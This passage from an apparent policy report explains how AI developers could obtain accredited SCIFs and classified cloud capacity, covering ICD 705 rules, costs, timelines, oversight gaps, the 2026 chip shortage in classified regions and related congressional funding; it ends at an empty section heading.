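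Reciprocity has not stopped complaints about duplicated work. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, argues that agencies have moved from managing risk as a whole to treating ICD 705 as a list of rules, which it believes raises costs and complicates projects. The U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) orders the Director of National Intelligence to plan a single system for tracking SCIF accreditations, with guidelines to reduce duplication between the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. The plan must also describe how companies could follow the progress of their own applications.

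### Changes since 2010

The original directive allowed older SCIFs to continue under the rules in force when they were last accredited, but they were expected to meet the new standards at their next accreditation unless they had a waiver. ICS 705-1 also allowed an official to accredit a SCIF once more under its previous standards if it had lost its accreditation less than a year earlier and had remained under at least Secret-level control.

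Officials revised the technical specification five times between 2012 and 2021. In 2012 they removed an encryption standard that commercial alarm systems could not meet. Later versions added the warning about prefabricated SCIFs, rules for sharing space with special access programs, and more detail on doors. The current version, 1.5.1, is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Its main addition is the chapter on allied officers.

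A larger change came on January 15, 2025, when ODNI sent out a memo on modernizing older SCIFs. According to Brown and colleagues, the memo ended re-accreditation under previous standards. They say it also required every SCIF to be reviewed by the end of 2025 to identify needed upgrades, which must be completed by the end of 2028. Fisher attributes the decision to China's and Russia's growing skill at intercepting electronic communications and getting past security systems.

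Stolley and colleagues described this as a "new ICD-705" that required radio shielding in the structure of every SCIF, and predicted that many existing rooms would need a complete rebuild. They appear to have overstated the change, since the 2021 specification remained in force and TEMPEST reviews had been part of the system since 2010. Owners of SCIFs dating from before 2010 could still have faced very expensive upgrades.

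Some parts of the government require more shielding. In July 2023 the Navy ordered approved shielding material for all its new and renovated SCIFs, including those that support Navy work, according to Adamo Security, a company that builds secure rooms. This blanket requirement fits poorly with a national system in which a specialist is supposed to judge each case. A Northrop Grumman representative criticized the lack of a government-wide policy on TEMPEST and ICD 705, according to ISOO's *November 13 2024 NISPPAC Committee Report* (2024), the minutes of a government and industry advisory committee.

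The modernization deadline then became much less clear. On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm says no single government-wide milestone remains and individual programs and sponsors increasingly set their own expectations. In July, Fisher was still giving the 2028 deadline. Cushman & Wakefield's account is probably the better guide because it deals directly with the May memo, though the firm has a commercial interest in advising contractors to keep building. It is unclear whether officials may again re-accredit older rooms under the rules that applied when the rooms were built.

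More changes are likely, as Cushman & Wakefield reports that the center plans to revise the standard and will not exempt rooms already accredited. An industry representative told the committee in March that a new ICS 705-1 was expected in the first quarter, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). He also warned that a tool the government was developing to assess TEMPEST risk tended to rate every case as high risk. If that continued, companies could have to pay for shielding almost everywhere.

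A developer starting a SCIF now should plan around the 2021 specification but ask its sponsor early about shielding. Even if the TEMPEST specialist does not require shielding, installing it during construction may be cheaper than reopening the walls to meet a later standard. Congress ordered each intelligence agency to estimate by June 2026 what it would cost the government to bring the agency's SCIFs into compliance.

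### Upkeep, withdrawal and oversight

After a SCIF is accredited, the company has to maintain the alarm, control the lock combinations, escort visitors and repair workers, and keep an emergency plan. If it renovates a working SCIF, the builders need either the right clearances or cleared escorts, unless a barrier separates them from the protected area. Significant changes to the room may require another review. The accrediting official or a representative also inspects the room periodically.

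The intelligence agency can withdraw the accreditation, for example if the room no longer meets the standard or is no longer needed. An AI developer that lost its only SCI contract could therefore be left with an expensive room that it can no longer use for SCI. If it wanted to keep the room ready for another sponsor, it would have to find out whether that sponsor could still use the one-year concession or would require a new accreditation under current rules.

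Different officials oversee different spaces, even within the same company:

| Approval | Who grants it | Who checks later |
|---|---|---|
| Company clearance under most federal contracts | DCSA | DCSA |
| Open storage area for collateral material | DCSA, or the company under DCSA procedures | DCSA |
| SCIF for most Defense Department work | Defense Intelligence Agency | Its accrediting official or a delegate |
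| SCIF for an agency with its own authority, such as the NSA | That agency | Its accrediting official or a delegate |
| Special access program facility | Accrediting official for special access programs | The same official, at least every three years |

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives oversees policy for the whole industrial security program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles industrial security for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. The Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have their own responsibilities under the contractor rules in the eCFR.

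Since January 2026, companies have been able to approve their own collateral open storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures, according to an industry representative in ISOO meeting minutes. SCIFs still need a government accrediting official.

The best recent evidence on how well the government oversees contractors is GAO's 2026 audit, although it covers DCSA and does not measure the condition of SCIFs. DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and found over 1,000 open vulnerabilities, in addition to the 815 violations. A vulnerability is a weakness someone could exploit to reach classified information, while a violation is a contractor's breach of the rules that could reasonably lead to loss or compromise of that information. A low count could mean good security or too few inspections.

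Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. With more than 12,500 cleared sites, DCSA would have to conduct over 8,000 reviews a year to cover them all even at the 18-month rate. It conducted a little over half that many. The comparison is rough because DCSA sets the frequency for each site, and many sites hold no classified material.

GAO also found that DCSA had not given its regional staff good enough tools to identify which risks were growing in their areas. In 2019, DCSA had begun moving oversight of some companies to a central office, the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, partly to reduce the workload of regional staff. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 DCSA employees in all, and participants in every group said the center had too few staff, did little to reduce risk and left companies dissatisfied. DCSA had not fully assessed whether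 the center was working. GAO made four recommendations, and the Defense Department agreed with all of them.

These weaknesses could affect AI developers that never build a SCIF. A developer that sends cleared engineers to government sites and keeps no classified material at its own office is the kind of "access elsewhere" company the center is named for. The government would still control the rooms where those engineers worked, but it might pay much less attention to their employer.

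## What a secure facility costs a developer and how long it takes

Volkov and colleagues thought that SCIFs in AI hubs could easily be cost-effective, but they did not work out the figures. A room for about 20 people is likely to cost one to two million dollars to build. That is a small fraction of the cost of a training site, so a large developer can probably afford it easily. Time is the bigger problem. Even with a willing sponsor, a developer could wait one to three years before anyone runs a classified computer in the room, and it can do little to speed up the government's share of the work.

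### Published prices, and a government check on them

In early 2025, Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* put the average cost of a SCIF at between $350 and $1,000 per square foot. In 2026, Plante Moran, an accounting and consulting firm, put it at around $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. In 2024, the builder Adamo Security reported averages of $600 to $750 per square foot for fitting out space in an existing building, though the smallest rooms could reach $1,800 and an 8,000-square-foot facility could fall below $300.

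Most of these figures come from companies that sell construction or advice and do not publish the projects behind them. The figures may also cover different things. For example, ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, quotes the cost that security adds to normal construction, from $50 per square foot for basic protection to $1,000 or more.

Government cost figures are scarce. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024) examined how agencies track SCIFs and make them accessible to disabled staff, but not what they cost, and found that even the government's central database of SCIFs was incomplete. The best official check is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a budgeting tool that expired in 2014. Under its method, planners start with the price of an ordinary office building and add a percentage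 for each SCIF feature.

A SCIF of up to 5,000 square feet in the United States, where the threat is low or medium, costs twice as much to build as an ordinary office. If the room needs radio shielding, the extra construction cost rises from 1.0 to 1.7 times the office price. Security labor during the project adds another 1.0 to 1.1 times the office price. The Corps's sample worksheet uses an office price of $252.40 per square foot, so the total extra cost would be about $505 per square foot without shielding and $707 with it.

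Consumer prices have risen by more than 40 percent since 2012, so those figures would be roughly $700 and $1,000 today. A developer might not have to pay for all of the security labor, though. The tool includes the cost of surveillance technicians to watch the builders, but most projects in the United States do not need them, according to a Navy briefing by Lynch and Heup (2024), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*. Without security labor, the extra cost would be about $350 to $600 in today's money.

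The builders' prices are therefore believable as rough estimates. The comparison is inexact because the Corps priced additions to a new military building at average US costs, while a developer would more likely convert a rented office in an expensive city.

### Why small rooms cost more per square foot

Every SCIF needs a design, a project manager, security oversight, an alarm, an access control system and a soundproof door with high-security locks. These cost about the same for a 300-square-foot room as for a 600-square-foot one, so halving the size does not halve the price. A second builder, Strategic Solutions Unlimited, makes the same point about rooms of 900 and 1,800 square feet.

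At Adamo's lowest figures, a 200-square-foot room costs $180,000 ($900 per square foot) and an 8,000-square-foot facility costs $2.4 million ($300 per square foot). The larger one has 40 times the space for about 13 times the money. A developer that expects its classified work to grow would probably do better to build one medium-sized room than to add several small ones over time.

Using the higher sound rating for interior walls and doors where it isn't required can also add more than 15 percent to the cost of the whole project, according to Adamo. An interior room in an office the company controls is cheaper than one with windows or an outside wall.

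### A budget for 2,000 square feet

A SCIF of 2,000 square feet would hold about 20 people if each had 100 square feet, including shared space. The budget below covers construction and five years of base pay for one security officer, the running cost with the best public evidence. OpenAI offered $158,000 to $225,000 in a 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, for someone to run its most restricted government programs, including its SCIFs. In another advertisement, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, it offered $203,000 to $275,000 for a role that involves building and managing secure facilities.

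| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, per square foot | $350 | $675 | $1,000 |
| Construction, total | $700,000 | $1,350,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Security officer, per year | $158,000 | $215,000 | $275,000 |
| Security officer, five years | $790,000 | $1,075,000 | $1,375,000 |
| Five-year total | $1.5 million | $2.4 million | $3.4 million |

The middle column is a reasonable starting point for a plain conversion. The high column is safer if the sponsor is likely to want shielding, as the Navy does for all its new SCIFs. In the Corps's tool, shielding adds about $350,000 to the construction cost of a room this size at 2012 prices.

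The officer costs nearly as much over five years as the room does. One officer could look after several rooms and programs, so a second room would be cheaper to run than the first. But the pay figures leave out equity and benefits, and a company that wanted cover for holidays and illness would need at least two people.

The budget also leaves out rent, alarm monitoring, guards and computers, for which there are no good public figures. Computers could change the total considerably. People who only read and write reports need very little computing equipment, but a server that runs a large model needs more power and cooling than an ordinary meeting room has.

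### From a sponsor to the first day of use

Published time estimates are hard to compare because "accreditation" can mean the final approval or most of the project. Plante Moran puts accreditation at six to 18 months on top of planning and construction, and warns the whole process can take several years. Area Development gives 12 to 18 months and predicted this could double under new standards. That prediction is now doubtful because it assumed an upgrade program that officials have since cut back.

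Bryan Construction, which has built more than 100 SCIFs, reports in *How to Build a SCIF* that reviews by the Defense Intelligence Agency can take up to seven months, while the National Reconnaissance Office is often faster. Soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive.

The timeline below counts months from the day an agency agrees to sponsor a company that already has its own clearance. The slow case uses Bryan's longest times for parts and for the final review. The other times are assumptions.

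| Step | Favorable case | Slow case | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the concept | 0–1 | 0–3 | Government |
| Design, security plan and TEMPEST review | 1–4 | 3–10 | Designers, then government |
| Delivery of doors and filters | 1–5 | 10–22 | Suppliers |
| Construction | 4–8 | 10–23 | Builders and parts |
| Final inspection and accreditation | 8–10 | 23–30 | Government |
| Installation and approval of computers | 10–12 | 30–36 | Government |

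Ordering parts early is the main way to save time. In the slow case, the developer orders nothing until the TEMPEST specialist has given advice, and the builders then spend months waiting for a door. If the developer ordered the door in month 3 and the rest of the construction took eight months, the room could be ready for inspection in month 18 and in use by month 31. But the specialist might later ask for a shielded door, and the developer would have bought the wrong one.

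In the Navy's process, concept approval certifies that there is a clear need for the SCIF that no existing one can meet. Other sponsors may apply a similar test, so a developer whose staff could easily use a nearby SCIF might struggle to justify a new one.

Finding workers can also delay a project, though less than some advice suggests. The national rules don't require cleared workers throughout construction or US citizenship for everyone on the site, although Plante Moran tells clients they need both. A sponsor may still insist on citizens, which leaves fewer builders to choose from. A security officer is harder to find than builders. OpenAI wanted applicants for its senior role who already had Top Secret eligibility, access to SCI and a current counterintelligence polygraph, so it could not simply have transferred someone from its ordinary security team.

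Money cannot remove most of these delays. A developer can pay for overtime, order spare parts and hire a builder who knows the accrediting official's preferences, but it cannot pay the official to review its plans sooner. Even Amazon, which has long experience of classified work, can be held up by accreditation. Its 2026 advertisement for an analyst to help get classified space accredited for a "U.S. Government AI Factory program" described accreditation as "on the critical path", meaning that a delay there would delay the whole program.

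In the year or more before the room opens, the developer will probably replace the model it planned to test there, perhaps several times. A sensible design would therefore allow for much more power and cooling than the first project needs.

### Building before a sponsor commits

A developer might want to save time by building first and finding a sponsor later, which contractors call "building on risk". This was fairly normal before ICD 705, because a company could build to the published standard and then have the government inspect the result. According to Adamo Security, officials grew tired of finding rooms that were built incorrectly or had expensive protection that nobody needed.

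The government has no duty to accredit a room built this way. A company could use the strongest walls and shielding in the specification and still fail, because the accrediting official did not take part in the risk assessment or approve the design. Adamo reports that the government accepts finished rooms less and less often, and it tries to talk customers out of building this way. Its advice is fairly credible because Adamo would make money from the projects it discourages.

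If its room were never accredited, the developer in the middle column would have spent $1.35 million on a space that could not hold SCI, plus the cost of any restoration its lease required. It could still use the room for its own confidential work, such as discussions of unreleased models. A later sponsor might also accept the room after changes, though these could require opening up the walls.

Small contractors sometimes take the risk because they feel they have no choice. Some agencies want a company to have a SCIF before they award it a classified contract, but the company cannot justify a SCIF without the contract. Large AI developers are in a better position because the government already wants their products. The agreements described in the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* give OpenAI, Google and six other companies a possible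 sponsor, but only if an agency needs them to handle SCI at their own sites.

A developer can start early in safer ways. An agency that has decided to award a contract but has not finished the paperwork will sometimes sponsor the room in advance. A developer can also hire its security officer, choose an interior room and settle the lease before it has a sponsor. These steps cost far less than construction, and most would be useful even if the SCIF were never built.

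### Using someone else's room

A company can do classified work without its own SCIF by holding a "non-possessing" clearance. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that this clearance lets the company's cleared staff see classified material at a government site or another contractor's site, but not keep any at their own office.

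Commercial shared rooms look like the cheapest regular option. In RADICL's podcast episode *Nooks' Sean Blackman on Classified Infrastructure as a Service*, the head of Nooks, a shared-SCIF company, discussed a price of $500 per user per month. At that price, twenty users would cost $120,000 a year. A room that cost $1.35 million to build and lasted ten years would cost $135,000 a year before upkeep, so building would probably save a developer money only if it used the room heavily for a long time. The better reasons to build are control over the facility, space for the developer's own servers, and a location near its engineers.

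Location is currently a drawback of renting. When Nooks announced new funding in June 2025, it listed sites in Arlington, Colorado Springs and El Segundo, near Los Angeles, but none in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Area Development, there are few providers, prices tend to be high, and some agencies do not let contractors rent SCIF space at all. A developer should ask its sponsor whether renting is allowed before it signs anything.

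The government has shown interest in shared classified workspaces but has not yet spent much on them. Federal Compass' *NOOKS CIAAS BASIC CONTRACT SBIR PHASE III* lists a September 2025 Space Force contract with Nooks that could be worth up to $470 million, of which the government had committed only $120,000. Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes widening access for small companies and universities and identifying the policies that stand in the way.

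The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, also plans to provide secure rooms for industry. In September 2026 it announced about 50 mobile SCIFs with their own information systems, to be placed at military bases, business support centers and other sites. Its reason was that building a fixed facility can take new suppliers "significant time and investment", which supports the view that rooms are a serious obstacle. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the announcement gave no deployment schedule, and Burkhart and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies will have to pay. A mobile unit could work well for meetings and reading, but it probably won't have space for a large AI server.

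An established contractor or a national laboratory that hosts the developer may already have the room, the computers and the security staff. The host's agency would have to agree, and the developer would have to fit its work around the host's. If the host also builds AI models, as Microsoft, Google and Amazon do, the developer might not want to bring unreleased weights into a rival's building. A national laboratory avoids that problem and may have weapons specialists on hand, which makes it a better place for some tests than the developer's own office.

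Traveling to a government site involves the least commitment. Suppose five engineers fly from San Francisco to Washington once a month, at an assumed $1,500 each per trip. The travel would cost the company $90,000 a year, and if each trip took two working days, it would take up 120 days of engineers' time. That is tolerable for briefings and occasional results, but it would be a poor way to run tests that need daily adjustment, because engineers would have to wait until the next monthly trip to try a better method.

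Most developers would probably do best to start in another organization's secure facility while applying for their own. They would learn how often their staff need access before spending much, and the work they did there would help show an agency that they need a facility, which the agency has to certify.

### What is known about rooms at AI developers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced an accredited SCIF in its own offices. The little public evidence available comes mostly from job advertisements, which show what the companies want to do but not whether the government has approved it.

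OpenAI seems to be well into the process. In Glynn Capital's copy of a 2025 advertisement, *Head of Industrial Security*, OpenAI asked for experience of building and accrediting several SCIFs "from the ground up". Its more recent advertisements, for jobs in San Francisco and Washington, include taking part in construction and accreditation, overseeing the operation of SCIFs and keeping them ready for inspection. These duties are consistent with OpenAI either having a SCIF already or still building one.

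Anthropic's plans are less clear. Its December 2024 job advertisement, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, linked the role to testing models for national security risks with government agencies and listed designing and supporting SCIFs among the duties. By August 2026 the company was describing contracts at both collateral and SCI levels in another advertisement, *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, which was for only the second hire on its industrial security team. Anthropic's staff may well do their SCI work in other organizations' SCIFs, since a team that small would find it hard to run several of its own.

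Some developers have restricted areas that could be mistaken for SCIFs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. The companies appear to have set up these areas to protect their own secrets, and nothing in the article suggests that the government has accredited the areas. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which suggests that the threat is real.

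## Classified cloud regions and the shortage of current chips in them

A developer that cannot fit a large AI server into its own SCIF could run its models in a cloud that already holds classified data. Amazon opened the first commercial cloud for Top Secret work in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle now compete with it. In 2026 these clouds did not have enough current chips, at least for intelligence agencies that wanted to run the newest models. If the clouds had plenty, most developers would need secure rooms only for people and their screens.

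### How a classified region is built and run

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions. Each region is a group of data centers that work together but are far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not stop them all. A classified region has a similar layout, with its own buildings, servers and cables. Users connect to it over the government's classified networks, so an analyst in a SCIF in Virginia can use a model that runs hundreds of miles away.

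In a public cloud, the systems that check passwords, record usage and watch for faults may serve many regions at once. A classified region needs its own copy of each, which has to work without contacting anything outside. Classified regions therefore tend to offer fewer services than public ones and get new services later.

The provider also needs cleared staff to run the region around the clock. If a server fails at night, the provider cannot hand the problem to an uncleared team in another time zone. It also cannot return a faulty disk to the manufacturer if the disk has held classified data.

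The provider's ordinary engineers write and test most of a classified region's software on unclassified systems. Staff then scan each update and move it into the region by cross-domain transfer, and cleared operators install it. If an update fails, the operators have to fix it themselves or describe the problem to the engineers without revealing anything classified.

Isolation makes a shortage of chips much harder to manage. A public cloud's many customers are busy at different times, and the provider can often send work to another region when one is full. A classified region cannot use chips in a public data center, even a nearby one, so the provider has to either install enough for peak demand, which leaves expensive chips idle at other times, or ration access.

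AI developers do not have to run this infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's Claude models reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the software company Palantir supplied it, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

### Authorization to operate, step by step

The separate approval that computers need is called an authorization to operate. In it, a senior official accepts the risk of running a particular system. Agencies have mostly followed the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Suppose an intelligence agency wants its analysts to use a developer's model in a Top Secret region:

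1. The agency defines the system, including which data it will hold, who will use it and what it will connect to. It also rates how much harm would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or made it unavailable.
2. Security staff choose controls from a standard catalog, such as rules for logging in, keeping records and installing updates. The cloud provider already meets many of them, so the agency can "inherit" those instead of doing the work again.
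3. Engineers put the remaining controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
4. An assessor who did not build the system tests the controls and reports any weaknesses.
5. The agency's authorizing official reads the results and approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses. Conditions usually come with a dated list of repairs.
6. Staff monitor the system for as long as it runs. A significant change can send it back for another assessment.

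The Defense Department announced a replacement for this framework in September 2025, with more automated checks and continuous monitoring. An official still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

Inheritance is the main reason to use an existing cloud. An agency that built its own data center would have to provide evidence for every lock, server and network switch. In a region that officials have already authorized, it can concentrate on the model, the data and the users. But the provider's approval does not cover those, so a model in a classified region depends on three separate decisions:

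| What needs approval | What officials judge | Who decides | What could reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Whether outsiders could get in, overhear or pick up signals | The accrediting official, if it holds SCI | Building work or a new use |
| The cloud platform | Whether the provider's equipment, software and staff protect customers' data | DISA for Defense Department clouds at Secret, an intelligence agency for most Top Secret ones | A new service or a serious flaw |
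| The agency's system | Whether this use of the model and data is an acceptable risk | The agency's authorizing official | A new model, data source or group of users |

The third approval is the most likely to cause repeated delays, because a commercial model may be out of date in a few months, while a wall can stay the same for 20 years. The delays depend largely on whether the official treats a new version of a model as a routine update or a significant change.

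Approvals also differ by classification level. AWS's page on its Secret cloud describes accreditation under DISA's cloud security guide, while the page on its Top Secret cloud cites a directive from the Director of National Intelligence. A system that an agency has authorized in one cloud cannot simply move to the other, although much of the evidence may be reusable.

Until recently, these regions mainly served government agencies and work done on their behalf. Contractors that wanted to run their own classified systems generally had to buy and maintain the computers. At the end of June 2026, AWS launched Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets cleared contractors and research institutions rent classified computing instead. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) reports that the service has a provisional authorization at IL6 and uses the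 same DCSA compliance framework as contractors' own classified systems.

AWS says the service cuts the time to set up a classified environment from months to days. Northrop Grumman was the first defense contractor to use it. An AI developer with a Secret contract could use it instead of building a classified server room, but would still need the other approvals. The service would not help with SCI or anything else above Secret.

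### The main regions and contracts

Amazon's lead in this market began in 2013, when AWS won a $600 million CIA contract, known as C2S, to supply cloud services to the whole intelligence community. Amazon dates its first Top Secret region, in the eastern United States, to 2014 and its first Secret region to 2017. It has since added a western region at each level. The western Secret region is recent. AWS was still planning to open it by the end of 2025 when it published *Highlights from the 2025 Amazon Web Services Summit Washington, DC keynote*.

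The CIA's next contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), ended the reliance on one supplier. In 2020 the agency chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, which compete for individual orders. C2E is still active. In June 2026 Amazon used it to offer intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030, according to Washington Technology. The credits reward agencies for moving work to Amazon's cloud but do not add chips to it.

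The Pentagon's equivalent is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Since December 2022, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have been able to compete under it for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. It can run until 2028. The National Security Agency has a separate contract with AWS, called Wild and Stormy. These contracts make computing easier to buy, but a high spending limit does not mean the provider has chips available.

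Among Amazon's competitors, Microsoft has offered a Top Secret version of its Azure cloud since 2021, in addition to its IL6 cloud. Google sells an air-gapped system that can run in a customer's own building without any connection to Google. Oracle operates isolated regions for national security customers. All three companies and Amazon signed the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. It was unclear at the time when the models would be available there.

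None of the four cloud providers appears to have published how many current AI chips it has in its classified regions. Amazon's capacity probably matters most, because intelligence agencies mainly run their classified AI models on AWS.

### The shortage in 2026

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that a shortage of current chips was keeping the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchips", and the classified clouds did not have enough of them. Officials worried that the agencies were falling behind in testing and using AI for Top Secret work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the story as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

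The story relies on current and former officials, most of them unnamed. The White House called it "selectively sourced" but declined to discuss the shortage, and the companies did not comment. The account is believable because it includes specific sums of money and Amazon had already announced a very large expansion for the same customers. It gives no figures for how many chips the agencies had or lacked.

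A Grace Blackwell superchip joins one general-purpose processor to two AI chips. Nvidia's best-known version puts 72 of the AI chips in one rack, connected fast enough to work almost as one machine. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, while many older data centers allow for 10 or 20 kilowatts per rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so the operator has to pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips.

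An older data center may therefore have plenty of floor space and still be unable to take the new racks. Ten of them would need 1.2 megawatts, as much as 100 ordinary racks at 12 kilowatts each. The owner might have to install pipes, pumps and heavier electrical equipment, and ask the utility for more power.

Older chips can still run very large models, but less efficiently. Many chips from the previous generation have 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 192, so the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would need at least two servers instead of one, and the connections between servers are slower than those inside a server. The model would probably answer more slowly and serve fewer people for the same money.

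Anthropic's Mythos model ran better on the new chips but could use the previous generation, according to the Inquirer. This suggests that the newest ChatGPT versions needed Grace Blackwell partly because of how OpenAI had built them and the software that ran them. OpenAI might have been able to adapt the models to older chips, but that would have taken engineers' time and might have made the models too slow to be useful.

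Officials were already relying on Mythos's flexibility. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain threat. Officials described this as a way around the chip shortage. Agencies could also do some work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Even a question without classified facts may show what an agency is interested in.

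Even with more chips, the NSA would have needed a separate agreement to use OpenAI's models, because the company's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

Existing classified clouds can therefore support only some frontier AI work. They can run capable models for many users and probably have enough hardware for modest fine-tuning. But in May 2026 they could not reliably run or test the newest models from every leading developer, and training a new frontier model there would have been far less realistic.

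### Why public data centers cannot simply be converted

AI companies already have large numbers of Grace Blackwell chips in public data centers. The Inquirer reports that they cannot quickly convert one of these buildings to classified use, because classified data centers must be physically separate and follow stricter security rules.

The chips would be the easiest part of converting an existing public cloud data center to classified use. The provider would first have to move its customers out, which could mean breaking contracts at a time when computing is scarce. It would then have to cut the building's links to the public cloud, install separate copies of the systems that run it, and replace the operators with cleared staff. Accrediting officials could also require costly changes to the finished building, as they can with a SCIF built before it has a sponsor.

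A better option is to move new chips into a building that is already accredited, if it has enough power and cooling. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version of this. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading developers, announced in July 2026 that it would run its cloud inside accredited data centers. Leidos, an established defense contractor, would handle accreditation and security.

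Constantin writes that the constraint is clearance, not chips. That may be true for CoreWeave, which has chips but needs a partner that knows how to work in classified facilities. For the agencies, the two problems are hard to separate, because they can't use chips outside those facilities for classified work. The companies announced a plan to work together, which did not immediately give the agencies more capacity.

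### What Congress has approved

The White House approved a $9 billion request to get the intelligence agencies the chips they needed, partly by paying for infrastructure that can support Grace Blackwell. Congress still had to agree to it. In the meantime, the administration was reprogramming $800 million that Congress had approved for other purposes.

Amazon expects to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that price, if each AI chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, $800 million would pay for roughly 10,000 chips and their buildings, and the full $9 billion would pay for nearly 120,000. The real numbers would probably be lower, because Amazon's total includes unclassified data centers, which are cheaper to secure, and not all of the $9 billion is for Grace Blackwell.

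Even 10,000 chips could run more than 1,000 copies of the trillion-weight model. The $800 million might therefore be enough to let agencies test the newest models and give some analysts access, if an accredited building with enough power and liquid cooling were available. Wider use by thousands of analysts, or by AI agents that work for hours on one task, could need much more.

No public record appears to show that Congress has approved the $9 billion. The money may be in the $87.6 billion emergency request, mainly for defense, that the White House sent to Congress on June 24. That request included $12.1 billion for classified programs, with no details. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, assumed in *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) that only about $1 billion of the classified money was for the war with Iran.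 The remaining $11 billion could include the chip request, but nothing public shows that it does.

Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the same request had no dedicated money for AI software. He works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges its commercial interest. Military commands mostly buy software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war had drained those accounts. A command could therefore gain access to new chips but have no money to use them.

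The regular budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October, has also been delayed. The administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defense, including about $350 billion that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. Rainey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that by late October this part was in serious doubt and officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion.

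Congress has instead passed a stopgap law that funds the government until December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the law keeps most programs at their 2026 levels and stops the Pentagon from starting new production. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* adds that the Pentagon may not speed up existing production or begin new multi-year purchases.

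These limits may not block every purchase of computing. An agency that rents more capacity under an existing cloud contract is buying a service, and officials might not count that as new production. But an agency held to last year's budget would struggle to find several billion dollars for the extra capacity. A stopgap can include exceptions for particular programs, although the public might not see an exception for secret intelligence work.

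In mid-November, the Senate's full-year defense bill was still a Senate Appropriations Committee draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), ready for members to consider. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, puts the total at nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Its opening list of priorities includes munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding but not AI computing.

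That omission is weak evidence, because Congress makes most of its decisions about intelligence spending in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026 says the details are in a classified annex. The 2027 intelligence bills may follow the same pattern. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also has a classified annex. The House committee approved its version in July with AI as a priority, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). These bills authorize spending, but agencies also need an appropriation before they can spend the money.

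Classified budgets are also large enough to hide the request. Forecast International's *Iran War Supplemental Deepens FY27 Budget Uncertainty* (2026) puts classified funding in the Pentagon's original 2027 budget at $98.7 billion, and the chip request would be about 9 percent of that. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the Pentagon's classified funding is requested in the Air Force department's budget, and that some members of Congress object when one organization requests money that another will mainly use. The $9 billion could therefore appear in a budget with no obvious connection to the CIA or NSA, and Congress could approve it without a public announcement.

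### What Amazon has promised and delivered

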